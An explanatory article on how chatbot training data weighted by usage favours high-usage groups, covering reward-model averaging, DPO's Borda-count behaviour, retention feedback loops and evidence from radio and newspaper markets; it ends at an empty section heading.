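# Whose Preferences AI Models Learn When Training Data Follows Usage

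## How users' conversations become training data, and what is in dispute

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude get their general knowledge from large bodies of text, and much of their manner from a later stage of training in which people judge their answers. Paid annotators did most of this judging for early instruction-following models. Companies now also use what their customers type, which answers they mark with a thumbs-up, and which version of a product they keep using. Communities that use chatbots more supply more of this data, and researchers disagree about how much that matters and what to do about it.

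In a hypothetical example, two communities of 1,000 people each use the same chatbot. Each member of the busy community sends 90 messages a month, and each member of the quiet one sends 10. For everyday questions, 70% of the busy community and 20% of the quiet one prefer a brief answer to a long one. A company that polled all 2,000 people would find 45% in favour of brevity and would train its model to write at length. A company that instead collected one opinion for every hundred messages would get 900 opinions from the busy community and 100 from the quiet one each month. It would find 65% in favour of brevity and would train its model to answer briefly.

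Deployment data consists of the conversations and reactions that a company collects from people using a released product. Usage volume is the number of messages or reactions a group sends. A low-usage group is one that supplies a small share of the deployment data, whatever its population. For example, a large country can be a low-usage group if few of its people use chatbots.

### From judgements to a trained model

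Preference data are records of which of several responses people like better, or of whether they liked a single response. To learn from comparisons, engineers usually turn them into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score *s* and takes the probability that people prefer response A to response B to be the logistic function of the difference in scores:

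P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce such scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs and trained the network to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score.

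In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then takes the place of the annotators. The chat model responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, whose strength engineers set with a parameter β, keeps the chat model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability under the model to its probability at the start of training, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

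In their standard form, both methods disregard who made each choice. This is called pooled training, which means fitting one reward model or chat model to everyone's preference data together. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the pooled preference as a sum of each group's preference, weighted by the group's share of the feedback. These weights follow from who sent feedback, so nobody has to choose them.

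Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proved that a standard reward model, fitted to repeated judgements on the same pair of responses, reproduces the share of votes that each response won. With one opinion per hundred messages, the two communities give brevity 65% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 0.62 points. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that lead. In their formula for the best model under this objective, the starting odds are multiplied by e^(lead/β). If the chat model began with no leaning either way, it writes briefly 65% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 490 to 1, so the model almost always writes briefly even though 35% of the judgements went the other way.

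### Where usage enters

AI companies can train on most consumer conversations unless the user opts out. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported the same default for most major chatbots in September 2026. However, under the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train on data from business accounts, or from other firms' apps built on its models, unless those customers opt in. A community that uses the models mainly through such an app therefore supplies little deployment data, even if it chats a lot.

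Usage shapes a model through the choice of prompts, the signals that training rewards, and the live tests used to choose among candidate models.

The choice of prompts matters even where paid annotators make every judgement, because the prompts often come from real traffic. The InstructGPT data were more than 96% English, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn what makes a good answer in other languages. Strictly proportional sampling would select nine prompts from the busy community for every one from the quiet community, but engineers often depart from it. Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts from any one user. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say the sample should ideally mirror traffic. They thin out near-duplicates and monitor language and region.

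A user signal is an action in a product that developers read as approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or continuing to chat. Developers can train a model to predict the signal and use its prediction as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant. At that rate, the busy community would leave 90 hearts a month and the quiet one 10, assuming both are equally likely to heart a message.

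Some newer methods learn from users' replies without needing ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that a model followed instructions better after training on ordinary conversations, using what users wrote next as feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a similar method that also uses each person's long-term history. Because any follow-up message can serve as feedback, these methods tie users' influence still more closely to how much they use the model.

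Live comparison tests, or A/B tests, come last. The company gives randomly chosen users a candidate model, keeps others on the current one, and compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). How much heavy users count depends on the metric. Nie and colleagues use a "breadth" metric, which records whether each person was active in each period of the test and averages over people, and a "depth" metric, which adds up all activity and divides by the number of active people. If a candidate model led busy-community members to send 5% more messages and quiet-community members to send 20% fewer, it would still win on depth, because average messages per person would rise from 50 to 51.25.

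Short tests skew even further toward heavy users, because light users may not appear in them at all. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit daily while each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test includes about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. A week-long test would include almost all 200, but by the same arithmetic, someone who opens a product on only one day in thirty would have about a one-in-five chance of appearing in it.

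### Annotators and users as sources of preferences

A company that pays annotators decides who they are, what they look at and what standard they apply. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of these annotators and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This suggests the models did not overfit much to individual annotators, but all the annotators had passed the same screening. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people.

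Han and colleagues argue for learning from users instead, because annotators who follow guidelines express priorities that researchers have set, and these can differ from what people want when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. They also list the drawbacks of user signals, which are sparse, binary and sometimes adversarial. Nie and colleagues found that their user signals stayed noisy after heavy filtering, and kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward.

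Another difficulty is that behaviour reflects circumstances as well as tastes. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of two academics who review papers. A professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per review, and an overworked postdoc writes 400. A system that treats length as a sign of care will learn mostly from the professor. Similarly, if developers treat continued chatting as approval, they will count it as a failure when a user on an expensive data plan leaves after one good answer.

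A company can hire annotators from communities that barely use its product, an advantage it can't get by refining user signals.

### Making the model differ between groups

The chatbot does not need to use one answer length for both the busy and quiet communities if it can treat them differently. Group-aware customization means making a model behave differently for different groups according to what each is found to prefer. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this in 2022 but warned that someone would still have to decide which groups to represent.

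Developers can adapt models to communities or individuals in several ways. The most thorough is to train a separate model for each community on that community's own material. An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared model and trained for one group or user, takes fewer resources. Developers can use fewer still by putting a group label or description in the context, the text that the model reads before it answers, so that a single model learns to respond differently to different labels. For individuals, a product can keep a memory of earlier conversations and feed the relevant parts back to the model. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar method, which turns a person's past choices between responses into a written persona that guides the reward model.

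All of these need information about the people they are meant to serve. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from, so developers pool people with similar tastes into groups. A low-usage group may have too few interactions even after pooling. An adapter for the quiet community would have a ninth as much data as one for the busy community, and a typical member's memory would also hold a ninth as much. The system of Li and colleagues gives a generic profile to a newcomer it has no information about.

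### Whose preferences count

Training on users' conversations involves a choice among rules for adding up preferences. Message weighting counts each message equally, person weighting each person, and group weighting each group. The table shows the share of opinion in favour of brief answers under each rule, first with the two communities as described and then with a busy community four times as large, whose members still send nine times as many messages each.

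| Rule | Equal populations | Busy community four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Message weighting | 65% | 69% |
| Person weighting | 45% | 60% |
| Group weighting | 45% | 45% |

Weighting by person and weighting by group give the same result when the groups have equal populations, but they can lead to opposite choices of model when the populations differ. Group weighting also depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting the original busy community into two groups with the same tastes raises support for brevity from 45% to 53%.

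Real systems often fall between the rules. A cap like the 200 prompts per user in InstructGPT moves message weighting towards person weighting, but only if some people would otherwise exceed it. It would not change the imbalance between people who send 90 messages and people who send 10. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, go further and infer from the comparisons how large each body of opinion could be, then align the model in proportion. Their method accounts only for people who gave judgements. Equal weights can also amplify chance errors, as the Stanford course points out. In the opening example, 100 opinions from the quiet community would have to carry as much weight as 900 from the busy one, so chance errors in those 100 would count for more.

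Four views of the problem use these weighting rules differently. Researchers who argue that pooled learning and fixed costs favour large groups treat message weighting as the default in practice and object to its results. Defenders of usage and competition accept message weighting because they see use as evidence of what people value. Most proposals to change the algorithm rely on group weighting, and some would train for whichever group the model serves worst. Advocates of deliberate recruitment rely on person weighting, since a representative sample gives every member of a population the same chance of being included.

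The quiet community's disadvantage may grow over time. If poor answers drive it away, it will send even less data, and the next model will suit it less well. In a toy model from the Stanford course, a 10% advantage in quality grows to 40% after 15 rounds, assuming that quality rises more than proportionally with data. Whether anything like this happens depends on how unequal usage is, how far companies let usage steer their training, and how much one group gains from another's feedback. If the two communities prefer answers of different lengths but want the same accuracy and clarity, the quiet one may lose little even though nine-tenths of the feedback comes from elsewhere.

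## The statistical case that pooled training favours large groups

Pooled training can disadvantage a low-usage group even when a company treats every message alike. It averages the group's preferences with those of larger groups, and the data may contain too few examples from the smaller group to learn its preferences at all. The harm may also grow if badly served users leave.

### How averaging works

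Suppose that people compare two responses, X and Y, to the same prompt many times. Group *u* supplies a share η(u) of the judgements, and its members prefer X with probability p_u. The probability that a randomly chosen judgement favours X is

p* = Σ η(u) p_u

A reward model gives its own probability, *q*, that X will win. Training adjusts *q* to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the choices people made:

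L(q) = −p* log q − (1 − p*) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope of L to zero gives p*/q = (1 − p*)/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = p*, so the fitted model reproduces the mixture. The groups enter the loss only through p*, so a divided population that favours X 65% of the time produces the same model as a uniform one in which each person is 65% likely to choose X. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same result for preferences over many prompts and responses. The result holds only if the reward model is flexible enough to match the mixture.

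In the opening example, let A be the busy community, B the quiet one and X the brief answer. A prefers X 70% of the time and B 20%, so the pooled preference for X is 70% minus half of B's share of the data.

| B's share of the data | Pooled support for X | Distance from A's 70% | Distance from B's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.5% | 0.5 points | 49.5 points |
| 10% | 65% | 5 points | 45 points |
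| 40% | 50% | 20 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 45% | 25 points | 25 points |

The result changes when B's share reaches 40%. When each message counts equally, B's share is only 10%, and its members would each have to send more than 60 messages a month, instead of 10, to change it.

As long as both groups share one model, their errors add up to 50 points whatever the weights, and usage determines only how that total is split between them. Most of the harm to B comes from being outnumbered at all. When its share falls from 50% to 10%, its error grows by 20 points, but a further fall to 1% adds only 4.5.

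### Lower bounds on the mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of groups. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, r(y, x) = ⟨φ, ψ(y, x)⟩, where ψ is a list of numbers describing response *y* to prompt *x* and φ is the list of weights. Let φ* be the weights that fit the pooled data and φ_u* the weights that fit group *u* alone. The distance between them, which they call the reward mismatch, satisfies

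‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector ψ. The term ε measures how far group *u*'s tastes stand out. It is the distance between *u*'s preferences and those of a reference group *j*, minus the largest distance between *j* and any group other than *u*. Distance here means total variation distance, which for a choice between two responses is the difference in probabilities. The example has only two groups, so the subtracted distance is zero and ε is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Multiplying by 1 − η(B) = 0.9 gives the 45-point error in the table.

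In their proof, Chakraborty and colleagues first show that moving the weights by some distance changes a preference probability by at most 4D times that distance, so a large gap in probabilities implies a large gap in weights. They then use the mixture formula to show that the gap in probabilities is at least ε(1 − η(u)). Besides linear scores, they assume Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited data and a single group that is farther from the reference group than any other. The last assumption matters because if two minorities differed equally from the majority, ε would be zero and so would the bound, even though averaging would harm both.

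The bound is also loose. If D is 1, it puts the mismatch for B at 0.11 or more, but moving from 65% support to 20% requires lowering X's lead by 2.0 points, which takes a change in weights of at least 1.0.

Their main theorem concerns the chat model rather than the reward model. A model's value to group *u* is the average score its responses would get from that group's own reward function, minus β times the model's distance from its starting point. The alignment gap is the value of the best model for group *u* minus the value of the model trained on pooled data. They state that

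alignment gap ≥ λ_ψ ε(1 − η(u)) / (64 β² L_π D²)

Here λ_ψ, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, is positive only if the features vary in every direction. L_π bounds how fast the logarithm of a response's probability can change with that probability, and is finite only if every response keeps some minimum probability.

The proof does not establish the bound in this form, because it puts the reward mismatch into a squared distance without squaring either ε(1 − η(u)) or L_π. Squaring the first term alone would change 0.45 to 0.20 in the example.

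The direction of the result still holds, because the gap exactly equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pooled model and the group's ideal one. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With β at 1 and no initial leaning, the pooled model writes briefly 65% of the time, while the ideal rates are 70% for A and 20% for B. The gap is 0.006 for A and 0.48 for B, about 80 times as large.

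Chakraborty and colleagues show that a single reward function cannot satisfy groups with different preferences if it does not distinguish between them. They call this an impossibility result and respond with an algorithm that trains for the worst-served group.

### When the prompt reveals the group

A reward model receives the prompt along with the response, so a group's influence depends on its share of the judgements on similar prompts. If A writes in English and B in Swahili, nearly all judgements on Swahili prompts come from B, and averaging does B almost no harm. The model can learn to favour brief answers in English and long ones in Swahili. Groups that differ in age, religion or region but ask similar questions in the same language don't have this protection.

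Language groups suffer mainly from scarce data. Suppose people react to one message in every 1,000, about the rate at which users of Meta's assistant leave hearts. A language with 10 million messages yields 10,000 reactions, and one with 50,000 messages yields 50. If the true share preferring brevity is 20%, the standard error of an estimate from *n* independent reactions is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), or 0.4 percentage points for the large language and 5.7 for the small one. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 21% for the large language and from about 9% to 31% for the small one.

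This understates the problem, because a reward model has to learn more than one number. If the reactions fell evenly across 20 topics, the large language would have 500 for each topic and the small one would have two or three. Even on a single question, the small language would need 1,600 reactions, from 1.6 million messages, to reduce its standard error to 1 point.

The effect of averaging depends on a group's share of the data, while scarcity depends on how much data the group has. If everyone sent ten times as many messages, the small language's standard error would fall from 5.7 points to 1.8, but an unidentified minority would be just as outvoted. If only the majority sent more, the minority would be more heavily outvoted, while the small language would have the same amount of data.

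But language does not always identify a group. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 227 countries and territories in 2024. They found that people in Asia and Africa used English far more than the languages spoken in their countries would predict, especially where models handled the local language badly. When a Swahili speaker switches to English for this reason, their reactions join the English pool, where other users outnumber them, and the Swahili data has one fewer example.

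A visible cue also helps only if the model learns to use it. *PAFO* (2026), a method for training reward models that take a user's history as an input, starts from the premise that such models still learn mostly the majority's preferences when they train on everyone's data together. It therefore adds a further round of training on the minority's data alone. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried to steer reward models towards particular demographic groups by describing the group in the prompt, but this was not enough to correct the models' poor match with several groups' opinions.

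### Why pooled comparisons miss strong preferences

The analysis so far has counted every judgement equally, however strongly the person feels. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model for a mixed population should instead maximize the average reward across user types, which are groups of people who would score responses alike. They show that DPO in effect maximizes a different quantity, the Borda count.

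The Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is here the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a given response to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO raises or lowers the probabilities of responses relative to the starting model in the order of their Borda counts. They adapt the proof from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which established a similar result for RLHF.

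In one of their examples, a majority of 90% and a minority of 10% both give an inoffensive response a score of 0.5. The majority gives another response a score of 1, while the minority finds it offensive and gives it −10. The offensive response has an average score of −0.1, so the inoffensive one should win. But each member of the majority chooses the offensive response 62% of the time, which is enough for it to win 56% of all comparisons. Each comparison records which response someone chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. The minority already rejects the offensive response almost every time, so lowering its score from −10 to −100 would barely change the data.

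The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. In another example, two equally common types of people disagree about which of two responses is best. If a third response, which neither type likes best, rises from 2% to 4% of the alternatives, DPO's ranking of the other two reverses, and more data would not fix this.

To see how often the mix of alternatives might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated reward scores for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating political leanings as user types. Changing the mix could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The scores were derived from survey answers under an assumed model of choice, so the results show that real disagreements can make rankings depend on the mix of alternatives, but they don't measure how often chatbot training goes wrong.

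A better algorithm cannot recover the average reward from the same data if nobody knows who made each judgement. The proof takes any population and adds a large block of people who are indifferent between all responses. If the original members shrink to a hundredth of the population but their preferences become a hundred times as strong, the average reward stays the same, but almost all the recorded choices are now random. As the indifferent block grows, populations with opposite average rankings produce nearly identical data, so no algorithm can reliably tell them apart.

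The result applies to anonymous data, but companies often know which judgements came from the same account. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two judgements by the same person makes it possible to approximate the average reward better. Learning that average exactly takes more information, such as a judgement from every user type on every pair of responses. Even then, with more than three types, any consistent training loss of the direct kind they study must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but a low-usage group may not supply enough data for its own model.

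Their experiment with a language model found a modest effect. They relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons as if three types of user preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on pairs where all three types agreed. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Since the types were equally common, the experiment did not measure what happens to a small minority.

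Shirali and colleagues also object to training for the worst-served group, because comparisons reveal only differences between a group's scores. Adding 10 points to every score B gives would leave B's choices unchanged but could change which group appears worse off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this ambiguity.

### What happens if badly served users leave

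The effects above would occur in a single round of training. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when a company retrains on whoever remains. The number of users in group *k* changes from one round to the next according to

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

R_k is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the current model serves it. ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k is the number of new arrivals. The company then fits the next model to minimize the average loss over all current users, so a shrinking group has less and less influence on it.

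Even a fair starting point can be unstable. In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, one group wants the model to output −1 and the other wants +1. The loss is the squared distance from the desired output, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. An output of 0 serves both groups equally. But if chance gives the second group 51% of the users, the output moves to 0.02, and by the next round that group has 51.1%. Its advantage keeps growing until the model serves only that group. They prove that this happens whenever a small change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses enough, relative to how readily users leave.

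Several assumptions make the outcome this extreme. Everyone reacts to the same loss in the same way, new users arrive at a constant rate however good the product is, and a single company serves everyone with a model that cannot tell the groups apart. A perfectly served group also loses no members, so it grows without limit. With ordinary turnover, each group's size would settle at b_k / (1 − ν), where b_k is its arrival rate and ν its retention rate. If two groups had equal arrivals but retention settled at 90% for one and 50% for the other, the group with lower retention would end up with 17% of users, a large drop but far from extinction.

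For a language group that the model can identify, the loop would instead work by reducing the group's data. If half of the small language's users left, its 50 reactions would fall to 25, and the standard error would rise from 5.7 to 8.0 percentage points.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested part of the model with an autocomplete system trained on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each typed ten tweets in one dialect and answered whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues fed the 1,000 responses into their equations to simulate many rounds. Simulated retention in the African-American English group was about 70% with ordinary training and about 85% with a method that gives extra weight to the worst losses.

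The responses support the link between training mix and willingness to stay, but nobody in the experiment left. The workers copied tweets in an assigned dialect, which may not have been their own. Their comments also suggested that they valued having slang completed more than having common words completed, so the training loss was an imperfect guide to satisfaction.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues later showed, in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), that standard fairness rules may not stop the loop. They proved that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling if a smaller share always means worse retention for that group and better retention for the other. This can happen even if the company equalizes the groups' false positive rates or their rates of favourable decisions. They propose equalizing whatever makes users stay, which requires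 the company to know what that is.

There is less evidence from chatbots. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimated that countries whose main language has little online text have about 20% fewer AI users than expected after adjusting for income, internet access, electricity and age. This is consistent with poor service discouraging use. They found no significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025, and the number of users grew in both sets of countries. But this comparison covers only one year, and the confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, compared with an estimated gap of 2.1 points in 2025.

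Badly served people may also stay and adapt. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of speech recognition in four parts of the United States, asked participants what they did when a voice system failed to understand them. In the three places where the study asked about slowing their speech, 71% said they did so, and across all four places about 27% said they imitated the assistant's way of speaking. Users who adapt in these ways keep supplying data, but the data contain less of the speech that the system needs to learn. Their share of usage could hold steady while the model continued to serve them badly.

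The loop also changes if users can switch services. Dean and Curmei (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analysed several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever serves them better. In the stable outcomes, each group uses a single service, and users overall can be better off than in the single-provider outcome that Hashimoto and colleagues described. Services in this model respond only to how well they predict for their current users, so the model does not address whether a small group could generate enough revenue to sustain its own service.

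## The economic case that small groups get less customization

A provider has to recover the cost of a customized model, and much of that cost is the same however many people use it. Recruiting annotators, testing answers in a language and retraining a model cost about as much for a group of one million as for one of ten million. A larger group spreads these costs over more people, so a provider with no preference between the groups will still customize for the larger one first.

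### When customization pays

Suppose that customizing a chatbot for a group costs $2 million, that each member would value the result at $3, and that the provider captures a quarter of that value as revenue. Providers rarely capture the full value because they charge everyone the same subscription or nothing. For a group of one million, the benefit is $3 million and the revenue is $0.75 million. The customization is worth more than it costs, but the provider doesn't build it because it would lose $1.25 million. A group of 10 million would bring in $7.5 million, so the provider would build a version for them.

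More generally, let F be the fixed cost, v the value to each person and s the share of that value that the provider captures. The total benefit exceeds the cost once a group has more than F/v members, but the provider needs F/(sv) members to break even. In the example, these thresholds are about 670,000 and 2.7 million. Groups between those sizes get no customization, even though it would be worth more than it costs. Smaller groups also get none, but for them it would cost more than it is worth.

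If the cost falls to $0.5 million, the provider breaks even at about 670,000 members and customizes for both groups. The group of 10 million would have had its own version anyway, so cheaper methods such as adapters and group descriptions matter most to small groups. The provider still has to pay to find out what a group prefers.

### Evidence from radio

Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (1999) studies how consumers affect one another when products have fixed costs. A preference externality is the benefit or harm people bring to others in their market by changing which products are viable. For example, someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, benefits from every neighbour who wants it too. A preference minority is a group of consumers whose tastes differ from those of most buyers in their market.

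Radio suits such a study because a station costs the same to run however many people tune in, signals reach only the local area, and tastes differ sharply between groups. Waldfogel used 1997 data on 246 US markets. He measured satisfaction by the share of people who listened for at least five minutes in an average quarter of an hour. He had separate figures for Black and other listeners in 100 markets, and for Hispanic and other listeners in 51. He counted a format as Black-targeted if more than half of its audience was Black. Such formats attracted 61% of Black listeners and about 3% of white listeners, defined as everyone who was not Black.

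The table scales his estimates to 100,000 additional residents, since the markets with data by race had an average of only 190,000 Black residents.

| Change in the market | 100,000 more white residents | 100,000 more Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| White-targeted stations | +0.46 | −1.28 |
| Black-targeted stations | −0.06 | +0.69 |
| Share of white residents listening | +0.04 points | No clear effect |
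| Share of Black residents listening | No clear effect | +0.3 points |

Each group listened more where it was larger, but not measurably more where the other group was larger. The results for Hispanic listeners were similar but less precise. Waldfogel could not separate the effects of most age groups, because cities with many older people also have many younger ones.

Waldfogel explains the fall in white-targeted stations with the example of a town where a fruit seller needs ten customers to survive. Five people eat only apples, and five others prefer bananas but will settle for apples. An apple seller can survive by selling to all ten. If five people who eat only bananas then arrive, a banana seller can open with ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes, and the people who eat only apples are worse off. Similarly, Black listeners in markets without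 a Black-targeted station listened to white-targeted ones, and many switched when one opened. But white listening hardly fell, because every market had at least seven white-targeted stations.

The study compares cities at a single point in time, so something else about large cities might have raised listening. Waldfogel adjusted for region and for how many people drove to work. A general feature of large cities would tend to raise listening in both groups, but he found that each group's listening rose only with its own population.

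Listening is an imperfect measure of satisfaction, though. Black residents listened almost as much in markets with no Black-targeted stations, where 17.3% were listening in an average quarter-hour, as in markets with four or more, where 18.3% were. A chatbot company could similarly mistake steady use for approval.

Chatbots also have larger markets than local radio stations. Waldfogel expected satellite and internet radio to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because a station could gather an audience from the whole country. A chatbot company can likewise serve Swahili speakers in many countries with one customized version. The groups at risk are therefore those that are small, or bring in little revenue, across a provider's whole market.

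### When everyone shares one product

Anderson and Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities in Media Markets* contrasts radio with daily newspapers, since a market tends to support only one daily paper. That paper's readers affect one another mainly through what its editors choose to print.

Economists examined this with newspaper sales from 269 US metropolitan areas in the late 1990s. They had sales by postal code but not by race, so they inferred each group's purchases from the racial mix of neighbourhoods and the size of each group in the wider area. Black residents were more likely to buy a paper where more Black people lived, and less likely where more white people lived. White residents bought more papers where more white people lived, and the number of Black residents had no clear effect on their purchases.

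How newspapers assign their reporters suggests why. Newspapers in areas with a larger Black share of the population had proportionately more reporters on entertainment, lifestyle and sport, and fewer on politics and business. In the four cities where the economists could compare competing newspapers, the ones more popular with Black readers had a similar emphasis. If the white population grows and the Black population does not, editors have reason to shift coverage away from what Black readers prefer. The main weakness of the evidence is that the economists inferred individual purchases from neighbourhood totals.

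A chatbot with one default style resembles the newspaper more than the radio dial. When the busy community in the opening example grows fourfold, the model's style moves further from what the quiet community prefers, even though the quiet community's size and tastes stay the same.

### When less variety amounts to bias

Fewer products for a small group do not prove bias. If a radio station costs the same to run for either group, someone who cared equally about every listener would also open more stations for the larger group, because each would reach more people. Waldfogel noted that fewer options may be optimal for small groups, since more variety might cost more than it is worth to them.

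Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore compare what it costs to reach one more person in each group. In their example, members of a majority of 1,000 and a minority of 500 use only the products aimed at their own group. The first product attracts a quarter of a group, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Products for the same group split its customers equally. Each product costs 100 to run and earns 1 per customer.

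| Products for the group | Majority customers in total | Majority customers per product | Minority customers in total | Minority customers per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 375 | 188 | 188 | 94 |
| 3 | 438 | 146 | 219 | 73 |
| 4 | 469 | 117 | 234 | 59 |
| 5 | 484 | 97 | 242 | 48 |

Firms keep entering while each product can attract at least 100 customers, so the majority gets four products and the minority gets one. The majority's fourth product has 117 customers, but it takes 86 of them from the other three and adds only 31. A second product for the minority would add 63 customers at the same cost. An imaginary planner who chose the majority's fourth product over the minority's second would have to value a majority customer at least twice as much as a minority customer. Berry and colleagues call such implied values welfare weights.

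The result follows from a difference between what firms earn and what they add. Let M be the size of a group, S(N) the share of it that N products attract, s(N) the share that each product gets, p the revenue per customer and F the fixed cost. Firms enter until revenue just covers cost, so M p s(N) = F. A planner who put a weight w on each customer would add products until M w S′(N) = F, where S′(N) is the additional share that one more product attracts. If both rules lead to the same number of products, then

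w = p × s(N) / S′(N)

The fraction compares the number of customers a product has with the number it adds to the total. It rises with the number of products, because a larger share of each new product's customers comes from existing products. If revenue per customer and the taste for variety are the same in both groups, the group with more products therefore gets the higher weight.

Real audiences overlap, so the sign and size of any bias have to come from data. Berry and colleagues used 2005 figures for 127 radio markets with listening by race and 83 with listening by Hispanic status. They first estimated how many listeners another station would add. On average, another Black-targeted station added 317 Black and 216 white listeners, while another white-targeted station added 104 Black and 500 white listeners. They then inferred what stations cost to run, assuming that every existing station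 at least broke even and that one more of the same type would lose money. Finally, they solved for the weights w_B and w_W at which each type was just worth its cost. With the average figures, the equations are

317 w_B + 216 w_W = cost of a Black-targeted station

104 w_B + 500 w_W = cost of a white-targeted station

They concluded that the market gave white listeners 2 to 3 times the weight of Black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to 2 times the weight of Hispanic listeners. Fixed costs and differences in taste can produce this outcome even if station owners are not prejudiced.

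The headline ratios also depend on an assumption about what advertisers pay. Berry and colleagues had no advertising prices for individual stations, so they assumed, based on earlier research, that a minority listener earned a station about 35% less. When they assumed equal prices instead, the white-to-Black ratio fell from between 2.4 and 2.9 to between 1.6 and 1.9, depending on the statistical method. The non-Hispanic-to-Hispanic ratio fell from about 2 to between 1.2 and 1.5, and in most of their tests it was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The evidence of bias is therefore stronger for Black listeners than for Hispanic listeners. If a chatbot's users in a poor country bring in less revenue per person, the provider has a similar reason to give them less weight, in addition to any difference in the number of users.

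Overlapping tastes matter even more. About half of Hispanic listening went to stations aimed at others, compared with about a quarter of Black listening. White listeners also used Black-targeted stations, whereas other listeners almost never used Spanish-language ones. When a majority enjoys a minority's stations, some of those stations exist because the majority listens, so their presence is weaker evidence that the market gives weight to the minority. Berry and colleagues calculated that if these two patterns had been the same for Black listeners as for Hispanic ones, the roughly 2-to-1 weight in favour of white listeners would have become a 30% advantage for Black listeners. The radio ratios therefore can't be applied to chatbots without knowing how much each group likes the versions made for other groups.

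### How data adds to the advantage of size

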